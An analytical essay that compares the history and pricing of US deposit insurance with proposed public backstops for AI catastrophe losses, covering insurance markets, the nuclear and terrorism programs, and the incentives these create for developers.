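According to the FDIC's history *Crisis and Response* (2017), 489 insured banks and thrifts failed between 2008 and 2013, costing the fund about $73 billion. The largest, Washington Mutual, had $307 billion in assets and cost the fund nothing. The others together had about $379 billion, so the fund lost roughly 19 cents per dollar of their assets.

A loss of 19 cents on the dollar is hardly better than the 21 cents that the Resolution Trust Corporation lost on its thrifts, many of which had been insolvent for years. A bank closed with book capital of 2 percent can cost the insurer that much only if its assets turn out to be worth about a fifth less than its books showed. Lenient accounting was one reason for the gap, but property prices had also collapsed, and closing a bank always loses some value. Still, waiting for book capital to run low was clearly expensive.

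The GAO reached a similar conclusion in *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011). Every bank that underwent prompt corrective action for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Those losses were about as large, relative to assets, as losses at failed banks that had not undergone it. The GAO found that earnings, liquidity and asset quality also helped predict failure, and it recommended adding a trigger that would take effect earlier than the capital triggers.

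The comparison slightly understates how well prompt corrective action worked, because it leaves out banks that survived by raising capital, merging or shrinking under pressure from the rule. Failed banks that did not go through the process may also have differed from those that did.

The inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve examined the same period in a joint evaluation, also in 2011. They concluded that regulators had applied the rule properly and closed critically undercapitalized banks promptly. Examiners had usually noticed a bank's problems before its capital fell, but they took formal action only after its finances had begun to decline. The deadline for closure therefore worked, but supervisors now delayed at an earlier stage, where they still had discretion.

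Rebel Cole and Lawrence White, the former Bank Board member, estimated in *When Time Is Not on Our Side* (2017) that closing failed commercial banks earlier would have saved the FDIC as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of what those failures cost it. That is an upper estimate, and closing banks because of loans that might still recover would also shut some that could have survived. Delay had accounted for about half the cost of the thrift crisis, so the problem seems to have shrunk but not disappeared.

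### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 from the same weakness that ruined thrifts in 1981. It had put most of its money into long-term government-backed securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the securities it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their book value, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity. That loss was not counted in its regulatory capital, so the bank remained "well capitalized" until the day it closed.

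Its depositors were very different from a thrift's. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit (Newsmax, *Raising FDIC Insurance Cap Would Help Smaller Banks Compete*, 2026), and many belonged to technology companies that talked to one another. On March 8 the bank announced a loss on securities it had sold and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were set to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank. Two days later, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, which also relied heavily on uninsured deposits.

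Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, reported in April 2023 that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had seen serious problems but had not forced the bank to fix them. They faced no deadline under the capital bands because the bank's ratios never fell into a band that required action.

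On March 12 officials invoked the systemic risk exception and protected every depositor at both banks, but not shareholders or certain unsecured creditors. The FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) estimates, as of September 30, 2025, that covering the uninsured depositors cost $16.7 billion. The final figure depends partly on a lawsuit in which Silicon Valley Bank's former parent is claiming $1.71 billion in deposits.

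The FDIC charged this special assessment to 114 banking organizations that had more than $5 billion of uninsured deposits at the end of 2022. They paid 3.36 cents per $100 of uninsured deposits above $5 billion in each of seven quarters, and the FDIC set the eighth payment at 2.97 cents to avoid collecting too much. A bank with $25 billion of uninsured deposits would owe about $53 million over the two years.

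Charging banks with many uninsured deposits made some sense, since a wider run would have hit them hardest. Taxpayers did not pay the charge. But it came after the two banks whose failures led to it no longer existed to pay. The charge could discourage future reliance on uninsured deposits only if banks expected the FDIC to use the same formula again.

Uninsured depositors can also escape a loss without the exception. When First Republic Bank failed that May, JPMorgan Chase took over all its deposits in a sale that the FDIC judged the least costly option.

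### Can a fair premium exist at all?

Better data might improve today's premiums, but Yuk-Shee Chan, Stuart Greenbaum and Anjan Thakor argued in *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* (1992) that a deeper obstacle remains. They assumed that a bank knows its own risk but the insurer does not, and that competition keeps banks from earning special profit on deposits. In the simplest version of their model, nobody demands extra return for bearing risk, and the insurer must charge each bank exactly what it expects to lose on that bank.

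A deposit insurer that cannot see how risky each bank is might try to make banks reveal it. Car insurers get drivers to reveal their risk by offering a choice between a high deductible with a low premium and a low deductible with a high premium. The Treasury Department suggested a similar choice for banks in 1991, with capital as the deductible. Safe banks would choose high capital and a low premium, on the theory that raising capital costs them less than it costs risky banks.

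A small example shows the difficulty. Two banks each buy assets for 100, and the interest rate is zero. The safe bank's assets will be worth either 110 or 90, and the risky bank's either 140 or 60. For each bank the two outcomes are equally likely, so both average 100. The insurer offers two contracts. One requires capital of 8 and a premium of 1, which is fair for the safe bank. The other requires capital of 5 and a premium of 17.5, which is fair for the risky bank.

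| Bank | Contract it chooses | Owners pay in | Owners expect back | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Capital 8, premium 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Risky | Capital 5, premium 17.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Risky | Capital 8, premium 1 | 9 | 24 | 15 |

The risky bank will pretend to be safe. The extra capital required in the safe contract doesn't deter it, because capital earns its full return in a competitive market, so holding more costs the owners nothing. The insurer can raise the requirement, but in this example the risky bank still gains by pretending until the requirement reaches 40, where capital covers even its worst loss and there is nothing left to insure. Below that level, the insurer must pay the risky bank to reveal its risk, and the price is then no longer fair.

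Profits on deposits can solve the problem by leading each bank to choose the contract meant for it. Suppose each dollar of deposits earns the owners 9 cents, and the safe contract requires capital of 35 and charges no premium. A risky bank that chose the safe contract would get free insurance worth 2.5 but would lose the 2.7 it could have earned on another 30 of deposits. It does better with the risky contract, even though it pays the full premium of 17.5. The safe bank stays with the safe contract because the risky one would overcharge it by 15.

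Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor concluded that fair, risk-sensitive pricing conflicts with deregulation. When regulators restrict competition, banks earn profits on deposits and have something to lose by misreporting their risk. This charter value would help the insurer find out how risky a bank is, but competition removes those profits. A bank can also take more risk after the premium is set, and no initial contract can fully prevent this.

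In *Fair Pricing of Deposit Insurance. Is It Possible? Yes. Is It Desirable? No.* (1998), Xavier Freixas and Jean-Charles Rochet found that fair pricing could be feasible under broader assumptions about banks and contracts. They argued that it would still not be the best policy for society, because some subsidy between banks can be worthwhile when the insurer has limited information.

A more practical reply is that examiners can inspect a bank's loans, so the insurer doesn't have to rely on the bank's choice of contract. Inspection won't reveal everything, but a premium can be useful without being exactly fair. Kendall and Levonian (1991), cited by Whalen, found that even a simple scale tied to capital could remove much of the mispricing. The impossibility argument is a strong objection to replacing supervision with pricing, but a much weaker one to using rough premiums alongside supervision.

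### Deposit insurance in 2026

Silicon Valley Bank's failure started a new argument about how much deposit insurance should cover. In March 2026 Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks introduced a bill giving the FDIC six months to choose a new limit, between $250,000 and $5 million, for business checking accounts that pay no interest. Mueller (2026), in *Lawmakers introduce revamped bipartisan deposit insurance bill*, reports that the senators had dropped an earlier $10 million limit after big banks and some community banks objected. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued that smaller banks are at a disadvantage because depositors already expect a rescue at the largest ones.

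House Republicans offered other approaches, including an emergency guarantee for such accounts and a study of higher limits, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills* (2026).

Supporters of higher coverage say that a small company cannot be expected to audit its bank and needs its payroll money on time whatever the bank has done. This is true of most companies. Higher coverage might also have prevented the run on Silicon Valley Bank. But it would not have restored the value of the bank's securities, and without a run the bank could have carried those losses for years, as thrifts did.

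Jealous argues in *A “Main Street” Bank Bill That Would Really Hurt Main Street* that the bill's additional coverage would mainly benefit large depositors and that banks would lend less to cover higher premiums. The bill would exempt banks with under $10 billion in assets from the premium increase for ten years, giving them more coverage at no extra cost. This revives the old problem of a guarantee whose price does not depend on risk.

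Coverage has already grown in a less visible way. A housing law enacted in July 2026 loosened limits on reciprocal deposits, a change Ludwig (2026) welcomed in *Congress has leveled the deposit playing field for community banks*. A reciprocal deposit network splits a large deposit into insured pieces at many banks, and each bank gets other customers' money in return. The depositor can have millions insured while dealing with one bank. The FDIC adopted an interim rule on reciprocal deposits that autumn, according to *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026).

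Premiums may fall while coverage expands. In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting starting rates by 2 cents for small banks and 1 cent for large ones. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the proposal would also raise the dividing line between small and large banks from $10 billion to $30 billion in assets, moving 76 institutions into the small group. Large banks could earn a further discount for preparing to be wound down, which they might do by showing that the FDIC could get quick access to their data (Bloomberg Government, *FDIC's Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees*, 2026). This discount would reward preparation that lowers the insurer's losses.

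The general cut is harder to defend on grounds of risk. Premiums for established small banks would range from 3 to 30 cents, so the riskiest banks would still pay 27 cents more than the safest, as they did before. Chris Summers of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City estimates that annual premiums at established community banks would fall from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion.

The FDIC's reason for the cut is that the fund had passed its legal minimum of 1.35 percent of insured deposits. But FDIC staff have calculated that, to stay positive with stable premiums, the fund would have needed more than 2 percent before the 1980s crisis and about 2 percent before 2008. Under the existing plan, automatic cuts would begin only above 2 percent.

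Regulators have also relaxed capital rules for some small banks. From July 2026 a community bank could use a simple leverage ratio of 8 percent instead of 9, and a bank that slipped below it had four quarters to recover instead of two. The FDIC, Federal Reserve Board and OCC's *Agencies finalize changes to enhance community bank leverage ratio* (2026) notes that 8 percent is still well above the ordinary leverage minimum. The change is modest, and the new ratio is much stricter than the Bank Board's 3 percent requirement, which counted goodwill as capital.

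A broader bill passed the House in July (Williams 2026, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*). *What Banks Need To Know About The Main Street Capital Access Act* (Charlton 2026) reports that it would ease capital requirements for new banks and make supervisory ratings more objective. More objective ratings could make premiums more predictable, but they could also make it harder for examiners to act on a problem that does not yet show in a bank's figures, which was the difficulty at Silicon Valley Bank.

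### Whether insurance still rewards risk

Flanagan and colleagues tested whether banks respond to underpriced insurance, using data on American banks from 1986 to 2023. If insurance becomes more valuable as a bank gets riskier but the premium does not rise as much, the bank should want more insured deposits and pay more interest to attract them.

The measure of risk was the share of a bank's assets in loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. A bank where this share was one standard deviation higher held 1.7 percent more deposits, and a larger fraction of them was insured. Riskier banks also offered slightly higher interest on deposits just within the insurance limit. Because they paid more and attracted more deposits, the growth probably came from their own demand for funds rather than from savers preferring riskier banks.

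Bad loans and deposits might be linked for other reasons, so Flanagan and colleagues also predicted each bank's bad loans from its lending mix three years earlier and later national default rates. The estimated effect on deposits was then 16.1 percent, almost ten times as large. This gap makes the size of the effect uncertain, though both estimates have the same sign.

The study shows that risky banks rely on insured deposits, but it doesn't show that insurance made them risky, because a troubled bank may be replacing uninsured depositors who have left. The data also include several years of flat premiums, so the average effect can't be used to measure how much the 1991 reforms reduced the effect.

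### Which repair mattered most

Prompt closure of failing banks seems to have mattered most, although it required funding. At the end of 2009 the FDIC's fund had a deficit of $20.9 billion, more than three times the FSLIC's deficit at the end of 1986, but regulators still closed 157 banks in 2010.

The FDIC could pay for those closures because it had made banks prepay three years of premiums, about $46 billion, and Congress had enlarged its credit line at the Treasury. A closure deadline would have done little for the FSLIC in 1984 without similar funds.

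Risk-based premiums probably did less to restrain banks before 2008, because most banks paid no premiums while making the loans that later failed. The least-cost rule made ordinary bank failures cheaper to resolve, but officials set it aside when they feared the effects of large failures.

This ranking is only moderately secure. International rules raised banks' capital requirements at about the same time as FDICIA, so they may deserve some of the credit. Most distressed banks were also cutting their risks between 1985 and 1994, and prompt corrective action did not exist for most of that period.

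## What a public backstop for AI losses would promise

A public backstop for AI losses would commit the government to pay for damage beyond what developers and their insurers can or must cover. No government appears to have enacted or formally proposed one as of October 2026. Researchers, an AI insurer and a Washington think tank have sketched designs, but none has given a figure for the price.

### Three promises called a backstop

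"Backstop" can also mean a limit on what a developer owes its victims, or a guarantee of the money it has borrowed. Suppose a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, causes $30 billion of damage and has only $10 billion to pay for it.

| Government's promise | Developer pays victims | Government pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | nothing | $10 billion |
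| To pay victims' losses above $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| To limit liability to $5 billion, with no public fund | $5 billion | nothing | $5 billion |
| To guarantee the developer's debts | up to $10 billion | whatever lenders lose | up to $10 billion |

A promise to pay victims can also subsidize the developer. If an AI system caused $30 billion in damage, a developer with $50 billion could pay for all of it. A backstop that covered losses above $10 billion and ended the developer's liability there would save its owners $20 billion. If the government could recover that money from the developer, the backstop would protect only the victims.

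Some states are considering limits on liability. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the think tank CSIS, describes an Ohio bill under which courts would presume a developer not liable for certain harms if a licensed body had verified its system. The Trump administration has instead embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in government and the industry oppose a liability shield because they think the threat of lawsuits makes developers manage their risks.

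"Backstop" can also mean government support for debt, and that meaning caused a brief row in November 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the government might backstop the borrowing needed to build AI infrastructure, then said that OpenAI was not seeking such support.

A debt guarantee is the kind of backstop most like deposit insurance, because a deposit is a loan to a bank. Both protect people who chose to lend, so the firm can borrow cheaply however it uses the money. This is why Merton's 1977 formula could price loan guarantees as well as deposit insurance. The victims of an AI accident have lent the developer nothing, and most could never have inspected its models, so promising to pay them doesn't remove a check they had provided on its risk-taking. Like deposit insurance, though, such a promise lets owners keep the profit from a risk while the government bears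 the largest losses.

### Who has asked for one

Lawmakers in Congress have concentrated on preventing losses. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes proposals including a bill to require audits of developers, another to require ways to shut models down, and a planned ban on "superintelligence." Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft bill that the developer Anthropic was promoting also focuses on prevention, by letting the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

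China has gone further in supporting AI insurance. In March 2026, four agencies called for a national system of risk reserves to back specialized insurance for AI and other favored industries, with pilots in three regions. CSIS presents this as a way to speed up the use of AI. The reserves would support insurers, but the proposal does not commit the state to paying losses above a set amount.

The fullest request for a backstop comes from the insurance business, in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI helped write it, though not every author endorses every claim. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in a public layer above its own policies.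 Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance on the nuclear industry's model, a requirement that needs no public money by itself.

### What insurers will cover

In April 2026 The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. CSIS says more than 60 insurance groups have filed such requests. W.R. Berkley drafted an especially broad exclusion, for claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover for a claim just because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved.

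Insurers may still pay for AI losses even when they have permission to exclude them. AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plans to use it. Many existing policies don't mention AI, so they may cover it by default, at premiums that insurers set without considering AI. Trout and colleagues report that such policies account for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision.

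Policies written specifically for AI are small. AIUC covers up to $50 million per customer, and its competitor Armilla up to $25 million. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, learned from insurers that a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes would cost 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. He expects that insurers would not offer much more than $500 million of this cover.

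Insurers worry most about many customers having the same accident. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million each, and each customer has a 1 percent chance of a total loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about 10 claims, or $100 million, and has well under a 1 percent chance of more than 20. If all the customers instead use the same AI model, and the 1 percent chance is of a flaw that ruins them all, the expected loss is still $100 million, but the insurer could lose $10 billion at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments, so AI risk looks closer to the second case than insurers would want.

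These facts make a stronger case for a larger private pool than for public money. A copyright settlement is an ordinary business loss, and Anthropic is paying its settlement from its own balance sheet. Trout found little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof. A judgment-proof company can't pay all the damages it could owe, so the part it can't pay doesn't deter it. Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions, with some strain. They think government is needed for losses above that level, from events such as a collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack.

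Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who study insurance law, doubt that there is a lasting shortage. They argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted," since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, a backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But a guarantee can change how much risk companies take even in years when nobody claims on it, and the thrifts' guarantee also looked cheap for 45 years.

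### Three designs

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a compulsory indemnity that developers would buy directly from the government. Trout and colleagues now favor a layered scheme in which private money is used first. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop but introduce it in stages.

| | Compulsory indemnity | Layered scheme | Staged backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
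| Who is covered | Developers training models above a computing threshold | Frontier developers | Insurers and developers, for certified AI catastrophes |
| Who pays first | Not specified | Insurers, then the AI industry | Insurers and developers, then an industry pool |
| Where the state starts to pay | Not specified | Above the industry's layer | Above the industry pool |
| What the state charges | A risk-based fee for each training run | Possibly a premium | Not specified |
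| Who supervises | A government agency, relying on surveyed experts | Insurers and an industry mutual, with possible state requirements | Licensed verifiers, plus an authority to certify events |

### Setting a fee by survey

Trout's 2024 proposal addresses disasters so large that no developer or insurer could pay for them. Because the threat of having to pay damages afterwards would not deter developers enough, he wants the government to charge them for the risk in advance.

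He gives no formula, but the simplest fee would be the damage from a disaster multiplied by its probability. A government agency would estimate the damage, and a survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probability. If the agency put the damage at $100 billion and the experts put the chance at 1 in 10,000 for a given model, the fee would be $10 million. If they put the chance at 1 in 1,000, it would be $100 million.

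Developers have a reason to report low risks. To encourage honesty, Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Experts give their own answers and also predict how common each answer will be. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30 percent choose "above 1 in 1,000," but the typical prediction was 20 percent. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. The other answer, which 70 percent chose and people expected from 80 percent, scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. People who hold a view usually think it is more common than people who don't hold it think, so an honest expert can expect their answer to be more common than predicted, provided that most of the others are honest too.

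Trout adds some protections. Independent experts would far outnumber developers, the agency could ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee, and the government would fine collusion heavily.

The survey can get experts to answer honestly, but if they share a mistaken view, the fee will be wrong, and a tenfold error about a very rare disaster could go unnoticed for decades. Because the fee is charged per training run, a developer that weakens its safeguards after paying would owe nothing more until the next run. If a catastrophe destroyed the government too, nobody would be left to pay, as Trout acknowledges, and the fee would act only as a tax on risk.

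Some of the money would go back into safety research through a matching rule that favors projects with several backers. Under the standard version, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would receive $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if one developer gave the full $4 million.

By December 2025 Trout was recommending private insurance before public money. He would require a few frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance for named catastrophes, and forbid them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. Ideally they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He still saw a use for government backstops but wrote that new methods of pricing them by risk need considerable work.

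### Putting industry money first

In the layered scheme, ordinary insurers pay the first losses. A mutual of frontier developers pays next, perhaps with help from catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. The government pays only the losses above those layers. CSIS puts the first private layer at roughly $500 million and the industry's pool in the low tens of billions. With a $20 billion pool, a $50 billion disaster would cost insurers $0.5 billion, the industry $20 billion and the government $29.5 billion.

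This gives developers a reason to watch one another, because a careless rival could cost them billions. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government, in return for covering the top layer of losses, could demand better security, more openness and perhaps premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of a model's capabilities, which no private evaluator could produce.

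CSIS proposes first building a database of AI incidents, because Congress would otherwise have to set the layers without that data. It would also have Congress define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies the event. As a warning, it cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion from a 2017 cyberattack. They settled only in January 2024.

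CSIS is less clear about which existing program Congress should copy. In parts of its paper, it calls for a backstop modeled on the terrorism program, but in its detailed recommendation it prefers the layers of the nuclear program. The choice affects who pays, because the nuclear program makes the industry that creates the risk pay before the state does. CSIS also concedes that nuclear power is a much simpler case. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, while thousands of companies in every industry may run the same AI model.

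### How the nuclear program charges

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave utilities the insurance they wanted before they would build nuclear plants. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers now cover about the first $500 million of losses from an accident, plant operators together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

Each layer has a different price. The private insurers inspect plants and add a surcharge for riskier sites. They may have judged the danger better than the government did. Trout cites a 1981 study that found their premiums implied one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000 years. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

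Operators pay for the second layer only after an accident. Split evenly among a hundred reactors, $13 billion comes to $130 million each, however well each one is run. When Congress added the layer in 1975, it gave operators a financial interest in one another's safety. But they did not form a mutual or an effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. This suggests that a bill due only after a disaster does little to make companies cooperate beforehand.

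In return for its own promise, the government charged each plant a fee equal to the plant's maximum power output times a fixed multiplier, so two plants of the same size paid the same even if one was much more dangerous. Trout observed in 2024 that the fee could influence how large a plant the operator built, but not how carefully the operator ran it.

Congress eventually phased out this indemnity and relied more on the industry's pool, partly so that operators would not count on public money. The government's role as the top layer is therefore less definite than the three-layer description suggests. Trout and colleagues note that the program has earned the government a modest net profit, but almost any fee would produce a profit if no accident reached the public layer.

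### How the terrorism program charges

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport ended up paying more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Major building projects stopped because lenders required insurance that developers could no longer buy. Trout and colleagues fear that an AI disaster could cause a similar freeze, and that the freeze could do more economic damage than the disaster.

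The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back to terrorism coverage by making the federal government their reinsurer, or insurer of insurers. If the Treasury secretary certifies an attack, insurers pay a first layer of their losses and the government shares the rest with them. The government charges insurers nothing in advance and can collect money only after an attack.

Trout wrote in 2025 that the nuclear and terrorism programs both charge "essentially flat rates" and make no attempt to price risk, citing his own 2024 paper, which describes the nuclear fee but not the terrorism charge. The nuclear fee rose with a plant's size, so it was flat only in the sense that it ignored safety. The terrorism program charges nothing in advance for its guarantee, so "a straight subsidy," as Trout and colleagues call it, is a more accurate description.

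Both programs led private insurers to take on more risk than they otherwise would have, which was part of the programs' purpose. A backstop can therefore put more private money at stake, as well as more public money.

But the terrorism program also seems to have made insurers less careful. Trout cites a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky, which compared the program with similar ones in other developed countries and found evidence of moral hazard. National insurance markets differ in many ways, so such a comparison can't isolate the effect of a free guarantee. The evidence is also limited to insurers, and doesn't show that building owners neglected their security. Similarly, an AI insurer with free federal protection might sell too many policies to companies that all depend on the same model.

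## Which conditions of the thrift failure would recur

A public backstop for AI losses would recreate some of the conditions that made thrift insurance so expensive. How far it would do so depends largely on whether it only compensates victims, once insurers and an industry pool have paid, or also relieves developers of their debts and liabilities.

### A price that ignores risk

Thrifts paid the FSLIC 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits whether they held Treasury bills or lent on Texas condominiums. A government could make the same mistake of ignoring risk by charging AI developers only for the computing power they use. American precedents suggest this could happen, since the nuclear fee rose only with a plant's output and the terrorism program charges nothing in advance.

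*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that even crude pricing has some value. If premiums depend on a company's size, its sector and how widely it deploys AI, a developer pays more as it does more. The paper cites cyber insurance, which is profitable even though insurers have struggled to assess individual customers. But thrift premiums also rose with deposits, and they did not slow Empire Savings, which grew more than twentyfold in about two years. A premium that rises with activity restrains a company only if it is large compared with what the activity earns.

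Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout was answering, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in ways that encourage safety. The speed of AI progress supports their doubt. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, an annual fee set in January would apply by December to agents that could handle tasks eight times as long.

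Investors might set a better price. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds on which each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to an independent safety score. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and demand 10 to 14 percent a year for taking the risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is far below the level where a public layer would start, but the government could see how risky investors considered each developer. However, the 2 percent is a guess, and the price of covering a $500 million loss is a poor guide to the price of covering a $50 billion one.

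Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the government require insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does with terrorist attacks. This would produce estimates before any disaster and show how much insurers disagree. A government could therefore avoid setting a price that ignores risk, but it would take effort.

### Funders with no reason to watch

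Insured savers lent to thrifts without asking what the thrifts did with the money. Nobody guarantees the money that AI developers raise, and their investors pay attention to risk. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the yield on the company's junior debt at around 8.5 percent.

But market discipline is weakest for the largest disasters, with or without a backstop, because investors watch for losses to themselves. A bondholder worries about a cyberattack that would bankrupt Anthropic, but has no financial reason to care whether the damage is twice or fifty times what Anthropic can pay. thezvi observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

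Insurers have better reason to look closely, because they pay for the harm. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, they often test a customer's AI in simulations before selling a policy, which amounts to an audit. But their policies are small. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

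A public layer that started too low would displace these private monitors. If the state paid for everything above $500 million, developers would have little reason to build a $20 billion pool or to inspect one another. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to insure themselves. Self-insurance would keep the companies' own money at risk, but no outsider would check what they do.

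This condition is mostly absent as long as the state promises only to pay victims, but it would return in full if the state guaranteed developers' debts.

### Owners with little left to lose

The owners of an insolvent thrift could gain from a bet that lost money on average. The leading AI developers seem to be in the opposite position. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says that investors expect the company to be worth more than $1 trillion when it goes public. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Trout's description in January of AI start-ups as burning capital at extraordinary rates fits Anthropic poorly.

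Headline numbers can be misleading, as they were for thrifts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly because the company had become more valuable and some of its financing could be converted into shares. Its operations brought in more cash than they used.

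An owner with a trillion dollars at stake has a lot of charter value to protect, but this gives the owner reason to avoid only the part of a harm that the company could pay for. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can release a model early by skipping a safety test. Doing so adds $2 billion to its value and raises the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand.

| $ billion | Gain | Expected loss | Net |
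|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Everyone, including the owners | 2 | 5 | −3 |

The owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so they count only a fifth of the damage. They would run the test only if the company were worth more than $2 trillion. If the possible harm is large enough, even the owners of a very rich company would keep the gains from taking the risk but bear only part of the losses.

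A backstop that paid victims the other $4 trillion would not change the owners' calculation. If it also capped the developer's liability at, say, a $4 billion share of an industry pool, the owners' expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $4 million. They might still hesitate, because they would lose the trillion dollars anyway if a catastrophe drove away customers or led the government to withdraw the company's models.

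A developer that is falling behind is closer to the insolvent thrift. Suppose it has contracted to pay $100 billion for computing capacity and its business is worth $95 billion. Its shares have value only because the business might recover, and rushing out a poorly tested model might be its best chance of recovery. If that failed, its lenders and suppliers would bear much of the loss, and strangers would bear any harm the model caused. Trout's 2025 article lists financial distress and the drive to survive among the pressures that distort how much care a company takes.

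Anthropic's contracts suggest how a leader could end up there. thezvi puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, though earlier reports based on drafts of the filing gave $450 billion and $518 billion. If Anthropic paid the $800 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe $80 billion a year, more than its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion would bring in over a year (about $67 billion). Revenue had grown 45 percent in three months, so the company is not in distress. But many of its costs are fixed, while its revenue depends on usage. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default.

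Optimism can have the same effect as desperation. Trout thinks the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, and having a large stake does not correct that mistake.

Ownership structure may help a little. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose. The founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Mutual thrifts failed less than a third as often as thrifts with shareholders, so it can matter who profits from a gamble. But Anthropic's founders and investors profit if the company succeeds, and no near-bankruptcy has yet tested this structure.

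### Fast growth on guaranteed money

Brokers let a weak thrift multiply its insured deposits within months. AI developers also grow very quickly, but with money from investors and customers who can lose it. A backstop that pays victims would not give developers a new source of funds.

A public backstop could still speed up the use of AI. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI rose by more than 300 percent in 2025. They also cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders admitted slowing their adoption of AI because they feared errors. If a backstop encouraged insurers to cover those errors, some of these companies would adopt AI faster. Supporters want a backstop largely for this reason, and faster adoption would often be beneficial. But each new user would add to the government's exposure, and much of that added exposure would depend on the same few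 models.

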